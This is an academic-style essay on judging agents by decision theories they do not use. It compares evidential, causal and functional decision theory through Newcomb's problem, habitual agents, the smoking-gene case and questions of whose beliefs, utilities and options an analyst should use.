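# Judging agents by a decision theory they do not use

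## What does it mean to apply a decision theory to an agent that does not use it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit, or ought to fit, its beliefs and values. According to its best-known doctrine, expected utility theory, the best act is the one with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it, and an act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Thoma's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a person deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. Suppose the year has a utility of 200 for her if the boat proves seaworthy and 20 if it does not, while a year at home has a utility of 100 either way. If the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not, sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should sail.

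Suppose instead that she never did the sum, and sails because everyone in her family does so at her age. Someone else can still do the sum and get 110 against 100. This outside party is the analyst, and the person, organism or program whose choice the analyst judges is the agent. The agent's decision procedure is the process that actually produces the act, whether or not it calculates anything, and in this case it is family custom.

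Judging an agent by a decision theory it does not use can involve a wider sense of "agent" than the common one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the word for an entity capable of deliberation and action, which would exclude a simple program and perhaps a person acting out of habit. But the theory's calculations require options, probabilities and utilities, which an analyst can sometimes supply for a creature that has never deliberated. The analyst can then claim that one option was best by a stated standard, though whether to call the result "rational" is a separate question.

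### Guiding, assessing and explaining

Thoma distinguishes three uses of decision theory that are easy to confuse. A person can use a theory to guide a choice she has yet to make. A third party can use it to assess a choice, by setting out the agent's problem and checking whether the act had the highest expected utility, or to explain or predict what somebody does. Buchak's handbook chapter, *Decision Theory*, mainly distinguishes a normative use (what ought this person to prefer, given what she believes and wants?) from an interpretive one (what must she believe and want, given what she prefers?). She adds a descriptive use that belongs mostly to psychology and economics. Her normative use includes both guiding oneself and assessing others.

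The interpretive use owes a good deal to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 wanted a way to measure degrees of belief. Suppose someone wants a prize and does not care in itself how a coin lands. If she would rather win the prize on heads than on tails, she must think heads is more likely. This inference works only if her preferences roughly satisfy expected utility theory, so the interpreter has to assume from the start that they do, which is something the assessor wants to find out.

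Buchak reduces the conflict by asking the interpreter to assume only that people come close to following the theory. Suppose someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but one day leaves it at home before a near-certain downpour. She made a mistake that day, but she still has the beliefs and desires that her other choices express. However, if an analyst may describe outcomes as finely as she likes and freely fill in preferences the agent never had occasion to show, then every agent counts as maximising something, and the analyst can never find fault with anyone.

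### Standards and procedures

Applying a decision theory to an agent that does not use it means using the theory as a standard for assessing the agent's choices. The standard determines which option was best, and the agent need not have followed it or even heard of it. Thoma says explicitly that an act can be rational by expected utility theory even if the agent never used the theory as a guide. She adds that a good standard might be a bad guide, as it would be if most people are poor at working out their expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb. The economist Herbert Simon drew the same distinction between "substantive" rationality, which concerns whether the choice is appropriate, and "procedural" rationality, which concerns whether the process behind it is.

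In his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single version of decision theory can guide, assess and explain choices all at once (see the review of the same title by Buchak, 2009). The mathematics alone needs filling out before anyone can use it, and he raises three questions about how to do that.

One question is what utility measures. If it only records what a person chooses, she can use the theory to make her preferences consistent, but an assessor cannot use it to determine how she should choose in a new situation. If utility records how good outcomes really are, the assessor can judge new choices, but the person deciding can judge how good the outcomes are only through her own beliefs.

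Applying a decision theory also requires deciding when two outcomes count as different. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Subjects tend to prefer saving 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same options are described by the number who die, subjects tend to prefer the gamble. An assessor has good reason to treat the two descriptions as one problem, but a psychologist who did so would predict the wrong choices.

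The remaining difficulty arises when preferences change over time. A woman who does not want to drink, but knows she will want to once she is in a bar, can look ahead and stay away. An assessor who considers her life as a whole might hold that she should go to the bar and keep to her resolution not to drink. But once there, she can act only on her present preferences, which favour a drink. Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, attributes this conflict between assessing choices and guiding them to a clash of perspectives.

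Bermúdez argues that analysts cannot avoid these problems by using a different version of the theory for each job. On his view, a standard has authority over us only because it governs the judgements of probability and value we use in deliberation, so a theory that cannot guide our choices cannot assess them either. He concludes that no version can do any of the jobs.

Buchak rejects this last step, with good reason. By Bermúdez's own account, assessment covers matters the agent cannot use the theory to deliberate about, such as whether she set up the problem properly. The authority of the assessment therefore can't come wholly from its part in her deliberation. Buchak also allows that one could keep the tie between assessing and guiding, and judge people only on what they do with the facts available to them. This assessment is weaker, and it is little help with an agent that acts on habit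 and does nothing with the facts. Anyone who wants to judge such agents needs Buchak's first answer, that a theory can be a standard for judging agents without being a guide for them.

### What a decision theory consists of

For the purpose of assessing an agent, a decision theory has three parts: a set of options, a counterfactual construction that determines what to suppose when considering each option, and an evaluation rule that ranks the options, here by expected utility under that supposition. Most of the differences between decision theories are in the counterfactual construction.

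A student in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* goes wrong in an instructive way. She can study for an exam or not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 after fun. She notices that 5 beats 1 and −2 beats −8, and concludes that she is better off not studying whatever the result. Her mistake is to hold the exam result fixed while she varies the studying. If she has a 90% chance of passing when she studies and a 20% chance when she doesn't, the sums are:

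- studying: 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1
- not studying: 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6

The verdict flipped because the supposition changed, while the options, utilities and ranking method stayed the same. An analyst could make the same mistake about a student who studies every evening purely out of routine.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared skeleton of these theories as one formula, which without its term for the agent's observations runs:

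EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The hooked arrow marks the probability of an outcome in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a, and the formula leaves open how to build that scenario. This approach follows the philosopher James Joyce's idea that decision theories share an account of value and disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". There are three main proposals for how to interpret the arrow.

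Evidential decision theory treats an act as a piece of news. The analyst asks how much utility she would expect on learning that the agent had done it, and writes this E[U | a], with an ordinary conditional probability. Anything the act is a sign of counts towards the total, whether or not the act brought it about. (Strictly there is nothing counterfactual in this, since learning a fact is different from supposing it otherwise, but it fills the same place in the formula.)

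In causal decision theory, the analyst supposes that an outside intervention sets the act without changing the act's causes, and asks what would follow. The formula is E[U | do(a)]. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that one fixes the act, recomputes whatever is causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else alone. An earlier version, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, uses the probability of the sentence "if she were to do a, then o would happen". Buchak stresses that one must read the sentence causally and hold the past fixed. On a "backtracking" reading, where one reasons from the supposed act back to whatever must have led to it, the difference from evidential decision theory largely disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains the difference by noting that an act can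 be auspicious, meaning a good sign, without being efficacious.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves propose functional decision theory. Two working calculators will agree on 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both compute the same function. Similarly, someone who predicts an agent by modelling its reasoning is more or less running the agent's algorithm. So the analyst asks what would happen if that algorithm returned a given output a wherever anyone runs or predicts it. If f is the function the algorithm computes and x is its input, the formula is E[U | do(f(x) = a)]. This is a logical evaluation because it varies a fact about a function.

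If f returns "both boxes" on some input, it does so necessarily, so supposing that it returns something else is supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions. Also, the function in their formula is functional decision theory itself, so an analyst judging an agent that doesn't follow that theory has to replace it with the agent's own algorithm.

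*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines the theory slightly differently. Its definition varies the agent's whole decision rule, the function from what the agent observes to what it does, while Yudkowsky and Soares vary the function's output on a single input. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent observes nothing relevant before it acts.

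The choice between the three constructions often makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the constructions agree whenever the act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. The student's case meets this condition if studying is correlated with passing only because it causes passing. The constructions can differ only when the act is a sign of something it does not cause.

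### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the standard case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

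Let utility be money, and let the agent be 95% confident that the forecast is right, as in the textbook chapter. The evidential sums are:

- one-boxing: 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000
- two-boxing: 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

To calculate the causal expected values, let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Setting the act from outside does not change p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The logical construction ranks one-boxing higher, as the evidential one does, because if the agent's algorithm returns "one box", the predictor's model of that algorithm probably returned it too, and the box is probably full.

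Philosophers have argued over the right answer for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the people who got rich did so because the million was already in the box when they chose. Similarly, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket didn't make them richer.

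The textbook chapter gives another argument for two-boxing, this one involving an outside judge. A friend has seen into the opaque box and can signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice before it arrives. The argument is strong if the right standard is what a better-informed friend would recommend with the contents of the box fixed. But that standard is the causal construction again, so the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that the contents should be held fixed.

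The evidential and logical constructions favor the same choice in Newcomb's problem but differ in a second case. Suppose smoking does no harm, and a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the textbook chapter's numbers, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer takes away 10, and the agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. The evidential construction favors abstaining, because the expected utility of smoking is −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 = −2. On the causal construction, smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares, applying the logical construction, also favor smoking, because a disease does not model anyone's reasoning and so its presence does not depend on what her algorithm returns.

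Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a follower of causal decision theory who could bind herself before the prediction in Newcomb's problem is made would bind herself to take one box. Judged by the standard of causal decision theory, then, the best procedure to have is sometimes one that departs from the theory. They count this against the theory because they want to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept the result. It is less of a problem for an analyst who uses the theory only to assess acts, since she isn't asking anyone to use it to make decisions.

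### A thousand agents who never deliberate

Unlike the people considered so far, the 1,000 agents in this example never deliberate. Half habitually take one box and half habitually take both, but each acts against habit 1% of the time, at random. The predictor identifies each agent's habit without error and fills the opaque box if and only if that habit is to take one box. On average, the 1,000 agents divide as follows:

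| Habit | Act | Number of agents | Opaque box | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 495 | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 5 | Full | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 495 | Empty | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 5 | Empty | $0 |

It matters that the predictor reads the agent's habit instead of foreseeing the act. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating every accurate prediction as depending on the agent's decision rule, because of a variant in which both boxes are clear. If the predictor in that variant simply forecasts the act, an agent whose rule is "take one box if and only if the million is missing" will falsify the forecast every time, so the predictor cannot be reliable. A predictor that reads rules avoids this problem. Among the thousand agents, forecast and act differ only because of the slips.

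None of these agents uses a decision theory, but an analyst can apply the evidential, causal or logical construction to all of them. The verdicts will differ, even though nobody disputes any row of the table, because the constructions treat the relation between an agent's act and its habit differently. The act is excellent evidence of the habit but has no effect on it, and the analyst needs an argument to decide whether a habit could count as an algorithm with a different output.

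An outside evaluation is well defined when its specifications fix exactly one expected utility for every option. The analyst must specify whose beliefs supply the probabilities, whose utilities score the outcomes, which options are compared, what the supposition varies (such as the act or the habit behind it), and what it holds fixed. This requires more than a ranking of the options. In Newcomb's problem, the causal construction puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead whatever the value of p, but neither option has a definite expected utility until p is specified. For the thousand agents, the table gives the options and payoffs but not what to vary or hold fixed. Until the analyst specifies that, there is no single answer to whether one of the 495 agents who took one box from habit chose well.

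## Whose beliefs, goals and options does the evaluation use?

An analyst can try to take the probabilities, utilities and options from the agent or supply her own, and the verdict may depend on which she does. In Newcomb's problem, changing only the beliefs can reverse the verdict of evidential decision theory.

### A friend who can see into the box

The friend who has seen into the opaque box and always advises taking both boxes resembles an onlooker in Nozick's reply to readers' letters, printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). In Nozick's version, the far side of the box is transparent, and somebody has been staring into it for a week before the agent chooses. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, credits the version with a friend to Drescher (2006). Carlsmith favours taking one box but admits that the friend's advice tempts him.

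The friend's advice fits the causal construction, but she would give the same advice if she were an evidential decision theorist. Let F be the fact that the box is full. Once she has seen the money, E[U | one box, F] = $1,000,000 and E[U | both boxes, F] = $1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, the figures are $0 and $1,000. The agent's act is still good evidence of what the predictor forecast, but the friend doesn't need that evidence because she can see whether the predictor filled the box.

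The agent, who can't see inside the box, averages over the same four payoffs and gets the opposite ranking, because evidential decision theory gives the full box a probability of 95% if the agent one-boxes and 5% if the agent two-boxes. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the box, but $899,000 less on average. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. So an analyst who says that one-boxing was best "by evidential decision theory" also needs to specify whose knowledge the evaluation uses. By that theory, one-boxing was best given what the agent knew, and a $1,000 mistake given what the friend knew. Causal decision theory ranks two-boxing first in both cases.

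### Should the agent defer to her?

It seems foolish to ignore a better-informed friend when you already know what she would say. Schwarz (2021), in *Preference Reflection*, develops this thought into the principle that if you prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B now. In one of his arguments for it, an agent registers a choice, learns what is in the box, and can then switch for a small fee. An evidential agent would most like to choose one box and stick to it, but he can't carry out this plan because he will pay to switch once he knows the contents.

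Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, also defend two-boxing. They offer counterexamples to the usual dominance argument and appeal instead to a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

Schwarz reports two replies from the evidentialist Arif Ahmed. Ahmed first denies that any act is objectively best, meaning best in light of all the facts. Schwarz answers that the principle is still plausible for more mundane questions, and what a box contains is such a question. Ahmed's second reply is a counterexample. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before tomorrow's battle, and a time traveller offers to tell him whether he will survive. Ahmed argues that armour is a waste of money if the soldier is going to die, and also if he is going to live. So the soldier knows that a better-informed adviser would tell him to buy drink, but he should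 obviously still buy the armour.

Schwarz denies that the adviser would say this. A soldier who hears that he will die, and then decides against armour, should think it quite likely that he will die of a wound that armour would have stopped, so he has reason to regret the decision even as he makes it. Schwarz expects people's intuitions about the soldier to divide as they do about Newcomb's problem, in which case the example does not help to settle the dispute.

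The two cases also differ in that armour affects whether the soldier survives, while the agent's choice doesn't affect what the friend sees. This difference supports deferring to the friend, since one could defer only to advisers who know things that the act can't change. But an evidentialist will ask why that restriction should matter, and the natural answer appeals to causation.

An evidential agent might prefer not to have such a friend. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case in which experimenters will reveal the contents before the choice unless the agent pays them $1. He knows that he would take both boxes if he learned the contents, whatever they were, and that the predictor has very probably foreseen this. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, paying to stay ignorant and then taking one box is worth $949,999 to him, and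 learning the contents is worth only $51,000, so he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein reject evidential decision theory, but they don't think this is the worst case against it, because the dollar at least prevents a later choice that the agent now expects to be bad.

An analyst doesn't have to settle what the agent should do about the friend. To find out which option would have paid more, she should use everything she knows, but to judge whether the agent did well with the information it had, she has to exclude the friend's view of the box.

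### Analysts who know how things turned out

An analyst often judges after the event, when she may know more than any friend could have known. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses agents who get reliable news from the future, and his examples also apply to her.

In one example, a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. An oracle has announced that it will land tails. If we suppose that the agent bets, and give heads a 50% chance under that supposition, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and the announcement makes no difference. Gallow agrees with other critics that this advice to bet is terrible. He avoids it by requiring a causal supposition to hold fixed every fact that the act doesn't influence, including how the coin lands. The bet is then worth −$50.

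An analyst who knows that the coin landed tails and is using her own knowledge should do the calculation Gallow's way. But a gambler who took the bet without an oracle had an expected gain of $25. If we call his choice bad because the coin landed tails, we judge him by information that nobody had at the time.

Knowledge of something the act did influence is harder to handle. Suppose a boy and his sister each have a gift from Santa under the tree, one containing a toy and the other coal. The boy can put a decorative sticker on either gift. An oracle tells him that the gift with the sticker will be the one containing the toy. Before the announcement, four combinations of toy and sticker location were equally likely. Now only two remain: his gift has both the toy and the sticker, or hers does.

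The value of stickering his own gift now depends on the order of two steps. If the analyst first takes account of the announcement and then supposes where the sticker goes, the probability that the toy is his is one half, wherever he puts the sticker. If she makes the supposition first, the toy is certain to be his if he stickers his own gift. Christopher Hitchcock proposes making the supposition first. Gallow thinks the announcement should come first, because a sticker can't change what Santa put in the gifts. He asks us to imagine that we can see inside them while the sister pays $90 to put the sticker on hers. Whatever we see, she is wasting the money. An analyst who knows the outcome has to choose the order before she starts, because she can reach either answer from the same facts.

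### Can an agent have probabilities for its own acts?

An evidential evaluation uses probabilities conditional on the act, which on the usual definition exist only if the act itself has a probability. Isaac Levi, whose slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn have argued that a person who is still deliberating has no use for probabilities of their own acts.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, sets out two of their arguments to criticise them. One starts from the idea that a person's degree of belief shows in the odds at which she will bet. Someone choosing between tea and coffee, who values tea $1 more, will pay $9 for a ticket that pays $10.50 if she has coffee. She will then have coffee, since she gains $1.50 and gives up only $1. But she will refuse a 10-cent ticket that pays 60 cents if she has coffee, although the odds are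 far better, because she would gain only 50 cents. Her willingness to bet depends on what she stands to gain and on how much she likes each drink, so it can't measure how likely she thinks she is to have coffee. The other argument is that assigning probabilities to one's own options is futile, because the probabilities can't help one choose between the options.

Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, reaches similar conclusions from a ban on circularity in choice, modelled on those that Bertrand Russell and others adopted against the logical paradoxes. Hájek (2016) takes the opposite side in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, where he tries to rebut the main arguments against such probabilities and suggests several theoretical uses for them. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, lists Joyce as another who thinks that deliberators can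 have them. Levi, replying to Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says that neither he nor Spohn thinks such probabilities are incoherent without further assumptions. Both claim that the probabilities play no useful role in deliberation.

Neither argument applies to an analyst. She can bet on whether someone else will have coffee without being able to order it for him, so the odds she accepts do measure her confidence, provided he doesn't hear about the bet. Her probabilities also have a use, since she is evaluating the act and doesn't have to perform it. (If she knows the agent's decision procedure, she may face the different problem that the act tells her nothing new.)

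Askell considers another limit, which would affect outsiders too. A free agent's act may sometimes be impossible to predict, even for someone with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent doesn't decide by chance. According to the web page *Newcomb's Problem*, Schlesinger recommended two-boxing in 1974 because he held that voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable. If free acts are sometimes unpredictable, an analyst will sometimes be unsure what the agent will do, but can still assign a probability to it.

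Even a causal evaluation can depend on whose probabilities for the act the analyst uses. In a case from Gibbard and Harper that Gallow discusses, a man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted the man would choose. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the prediction is perfect. The causal expected utility of going to Aleppo is then the probability that the man goes to Damascus, and the causal expected utility of going to Damascus is the probability that he goes to Aleppo. If the man thinks he is equally likely to go to either city, each is worth 0.5. An analyst who has watched him pack for Aleppo, and is 90% sure that he will go there, gets 0.1 for Aleppo and 0.9 for Damascus. She would therefore judge going to Aleppo a bad mistake, even though the two cities are equally good by his own probabilities.

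### Crediting the agent with a belief

An analyst who uses the agent's own beliefs still has to find out what they are. If she has enough freedom in choosing which beliefs to attribute to the agent, she can reverse the verdict of causal decision theory.

An agent who one-boxes falls $1,000 short by the causal standard. But a predictor could make accurate predictions by simulating the agent in detail, and the simulated agent would presumably see two boxes just as the real one does. So perhaps this agent believes that it might be the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers an agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half, and calculates that one-boxing comes out ahead by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000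 = $499,500. Any probability of being the simulation above 1 in 1,001 is enough, as long as the simulated agent cares about what the real one wins.

To find out how far this approach extends, Cooper and colleagues ask whether, in every problem like Newcomb's, some reasonable beliefs about who and where one is would lead causal decision theory to endorse the policy that is best in advance. They count a policy as best in advance if it has the highest expected utility, allowing for everything that varies with it, including predictions and the behaviour of similar agents. They describe each such dependence by a function F. For example, if the agent cooperates with probability p, F(p) could be the probability that her twin cooperates.

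When F is a polynomial of the right kind, they can replace the twin with something that runs a fixed number of simulations of the agent and acts on the results. In their example, F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The twin would produce the same function if she ran three simulations, copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. This twin decides on two separate awakenings, so she runs six simulations in all, and the agent should give a probability of only 1/7 to being the real agent rather than a simulation.

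If F is continuous but not such a polynomial, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes. If F is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can also assign the beliefs without positing any simulations. Given those beliefs, causal decision theory allows every policy that is best in advance, though it may allow others too.

If F jumps, so that a tiny change in the agent's policy makes a large difference to the twin's, then in some problems no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always secure the result. The method assumes that actions at different times are independent of one another once the policies are fixed.

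Cooper and colleagues ask what an agent could reasonably believe, not what a particular agent does believe. Someone who takes one box out of habit has not shown that she suspects she is a simulation. If the analyst attributes that suspicion to her only because it makes her choice correct by the causal standard, the standard no longer tests anything. The analyst needs independent evidence, such as other choices that make sense only if she takes the possibility seriously.

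### Utilities for an agent that may not have any

The standard way to find an agent's utilities is to infer them from its preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem: if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers choices in which nobody tells the agent the probabilities, and it derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. As Buchak points out, the agent doesn't need to know its own utility function by introspection.

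The utilities are fixed only up to a choice of zero and unit. In the example of the year on a boat, sailing wins by 110 to 100. If we double every utility and add 10, it wins by 230 to 210. The ranking stays the same, but the size of a single utility means nothing by itself.

If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of the representation theorem, no utility function represents them. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. No three numbers can represent these preferences. An analyst can call them inconsistent and point out that a trader could swap him from one drink to the next until he was back where he started, charging a little for each swap. But she can't use the theorem to say which drink was best for him.

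Buchak distinguishes two meanings of "maximize expected utility". The first is that you should maximise the expectation of the utility function you have. The second is only that your preferences should be consistent, so that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise. An analyst can find that an agent chose a worse option by its own standards only if the agent has a utility function and fails to maximise its expectation. This is possible if utility is a real strength of desire, and Buchak argues that in many cases it is possible even if preferences partly define the desires. It is impossible if a utility function merely summarises preferences, because then an agent that does not maximise expected utility has no utility function.

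Even when an agent satisfies the axioms, the function may misdescribe what is going on inside it. Buchak cites Lyle Zynda's example of an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability and who doesn't maximise expected utility relative to those beliefs, but who has exactly the same preferences as someone who follows the theory.

For an agent with inconsistent preferences, or with too few to test, the analyst has to supply a utility function. Scoring Newcomb's problem in dollars is an easy way to do this. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, suggests a more principled source, the agent's designer. He starts from the fact that real agents can't do all the calculations. A speed chess player who knows her computer opponent's specifications has all the information she needs to maximise her chance of winning, but no time to use it. Tash builds on work by Stuart Russell and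 Eric Wefald, who treat the problem as one for a designer, who chooses which agent to build given the limits on the agent's resources.

On this view the agent is an algorithm running in the world, and Tash doubts that the concept of choice naturally applies to it. The designer chooses among the agents she could build, and decision theory applies to that choice. Rationality is then a relation between an agent and a designer, and no agent can assess its own. To assess whether the designer used her own time well, someone else has to treat her as an agent.

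Tash's account suits agents that have no utilities of their own, and under it a chess program isn't irrational for skipping a calculation that nobody could finish. But the verdict then depends on the designer's aims. Suppose a toy company builds a chess program that loses narrowly to children so that they keep playing. The program plays very well relative to the company's aims, though badly relative to the aim of winning. Any preferences the program itself had wouldn't affect the verdict. The account is also hard to apply to the woman who goes sailing because her family always has, since nobody designed her. An analyst could take the designer's place and ask which agent to build, but then the aims would be the analyst's.

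### What the agent could have done

Even when beliefs and utilities are settled, an act is best only relative to a set of options. Herbert Simon's model of limited rationality, as Tash describes it, has the agent look at a subset of the possible plans and settle for one that is good enough. Suppose a chess program examines five of its thirty legal moves and plays the best of them. An analyst who compares the move with those five will find no fault in it, but if she compares it with all thirty, she may find that the program missed a win.

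If the test counts only the options that the decision procedure considers, it is too easy to pass. An agent does better by considering fewer options, and an agent acting from pure habit considers only one, which is automatically the best of those considered. By this test, none of the thousand habitual agents in Newcomb's problem could choose badly, including the ones who slipped.

Counting everything the agent could physically do as an option makes the test too hard. Tash takes an example from Ian Hacking, in which an agent has to bet on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger. It can guess, or it can do the multiplications, which takes work. It is always physically able to bet on the larger product, but it can't follow the instruction "bet on the larger product" without finding out which one that is. Doing that work might leave the agent worse off than a wrong guess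 would.

A purely physical test also allows acts that whoever posed the problem meant to exclude. A reader in Gardner's column proposed offering, before choosing, to sell another person the contents of whatever one takes, for $10,000. Assuming the other person accepts, selling can be the best act according to causal decision theory. Taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, where p is the probability that the opaque box is full, so selling is better whenever p is below 0.9%, as it is for an agent who is almost certain that the predictor expected two-boxing. She may never have thought of selling, and the analyst has to decide whether to fault her for that.

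A fixed program raises a more basic difficulty, because its code and input determine what it will do. To count any other act as an option, the analyst has to suppose that something about the program or its execution was different.

A reasonable middle course, close to Tash's, is to ask what another procedure could have achieved with the same information, time and equipment. The analyst counts a win in chess as an option the program should have had if rival programs would have found it on the same machine within the same few seconds, and leaves it off the list if no program could have. To apply this test, she needs to know what else could have run on the machine, which may be harder to establish than the list of legal moves.

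## What does an evidential evaluation of another agent's act measure?

An evidential evaluation treats an act as news. This is slightly odd for an agent considering her own choice, since she decides what she will do rather than learning it, but it suits an onlooker better. If an analyst could buy an agent's winnings in Newcomb's problem after seeing what the agent took but before anyone opened the opaque box, the most the analyst should pay is E[U | a].

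She can estimate it by watching. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, it is enough to observe similar agents facing the same problem and to record what they saw, what they did and how they fared. (A causal evaluation would in principle call for an experiment that assigns acts at random.) For the thousand habitual agents, the records are already in the table. Five hundred agents took one box and five hundred took both, and their average winnings were:

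- one box: (495 × $1,000,000 + 5 × $0) / 500 = $990,000
- both boxes: (5 × $1,001,000 + 495 × $1,000) / 500 = $11,000

The evidential evaluation therefore puts one-boxing ahead by $979,000, although the choice itself determines only whether the agent gets the $1,000 in the clear box. A convinced two-boxer can accept both averages, because they measure only how the agents who did each act fared.

### When the analyst knows the habit

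Suppose the analyst, still using evidential decision theory, learns an agent's habit and compares the agent only with others who share it. Two-boxing now comes out $1,000 ahead, whichever habit it is.

The agent's habit screens off the act from the contents of the box. If F is the proposition that the box is full and h is the habit, then P(F | a, h) = P(F | h) for either act a. Once the analyst knows the habit, learning the act gives her no further evidence about whether the box is full.

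Knowing the agent's habit can screen off the act from the box's contents without revealing them. In this example it happens to reveal them too, so the analyst might seem to be in the same position as the friend who sees into the box. Suppose instead that the predictor misreads one habit in ten. An analyst who knows that the agent habitually takes one box is then 90% sure that the box is full, whatever the agent does. She values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000. If she didn't know the habit, she would value them at $892,000 and $109,000.

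However, the analyst has to know the habit very well. Suppose again that the predictor never errs, and that she is 99% sure, from watching an agent, that its habit is to take one box. If it now takes both boxes, either it has that habit and slipped, or she was wrong about the habit. With a 1% slip rate these are equally likely, so two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, while one-boxing is worth about $999,900. Two-boxing ranks higher only if her chance of being wrong about the habit is below about 1 in 100,000.

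The choice of "similar agents" can have the same effect as knowledge of the habit. Suppose the organisers seat habitual one-boxers in one room and habitual two-boxers in another. An analyst who pools the rooms gets an average of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. An analyst who compares agents only within each room finds that those who took both boxes did better by exactly $1,000, even if she has never heard of the habits. Statisticians call the group that supplies the averages the reference class. An analyst who reports an evidential verdict on an agent therefore has to state both her reference class and what she knew about the agent's decision procedure.

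### Smokers who can feel the desire

Evidential decision theorists have used screening off to defend their theory as a guide to action. Their usual example is the gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The evidential evaluation gave −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, which makes the theory look foolish because giving up smoking would not remove the gene.

The reply is known as the tickle defence. The gene works by causing a desire, and a person can usually tell whether she has a desire. Suppose a woman feels it. She should already think it likely that she has the gene, and lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence. To keep the sums simple, let her probability of cancer be 0.8 whether or not she smokes:

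- smoking: −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7
- abstaining: −10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = −8

If she feels no desire, her probability of cancer is 0.2 either way, and the figures are −1 for smoking and −2 for not smoking. In both cases smoking is better by 1, as it is on the causal construction.

But an analyst who sees only whether the person smokes does not have this evidence. If nearly everyone with the desire smokes and hardly anyone else does, about 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, so her evidential evaluation remains −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking. She and the smoker use the same theory and utilities but rank the options in opposite orders. She could find out about the desire by asking the smoker.

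The analyst can also have evidence that the agent lacks, such as the result of a genetic test when the agent doesn't know why she smokes. The test screens off smoking from cancer for the analyst, who then finds smoking better by 1, but smoking is still bad news for the agent.

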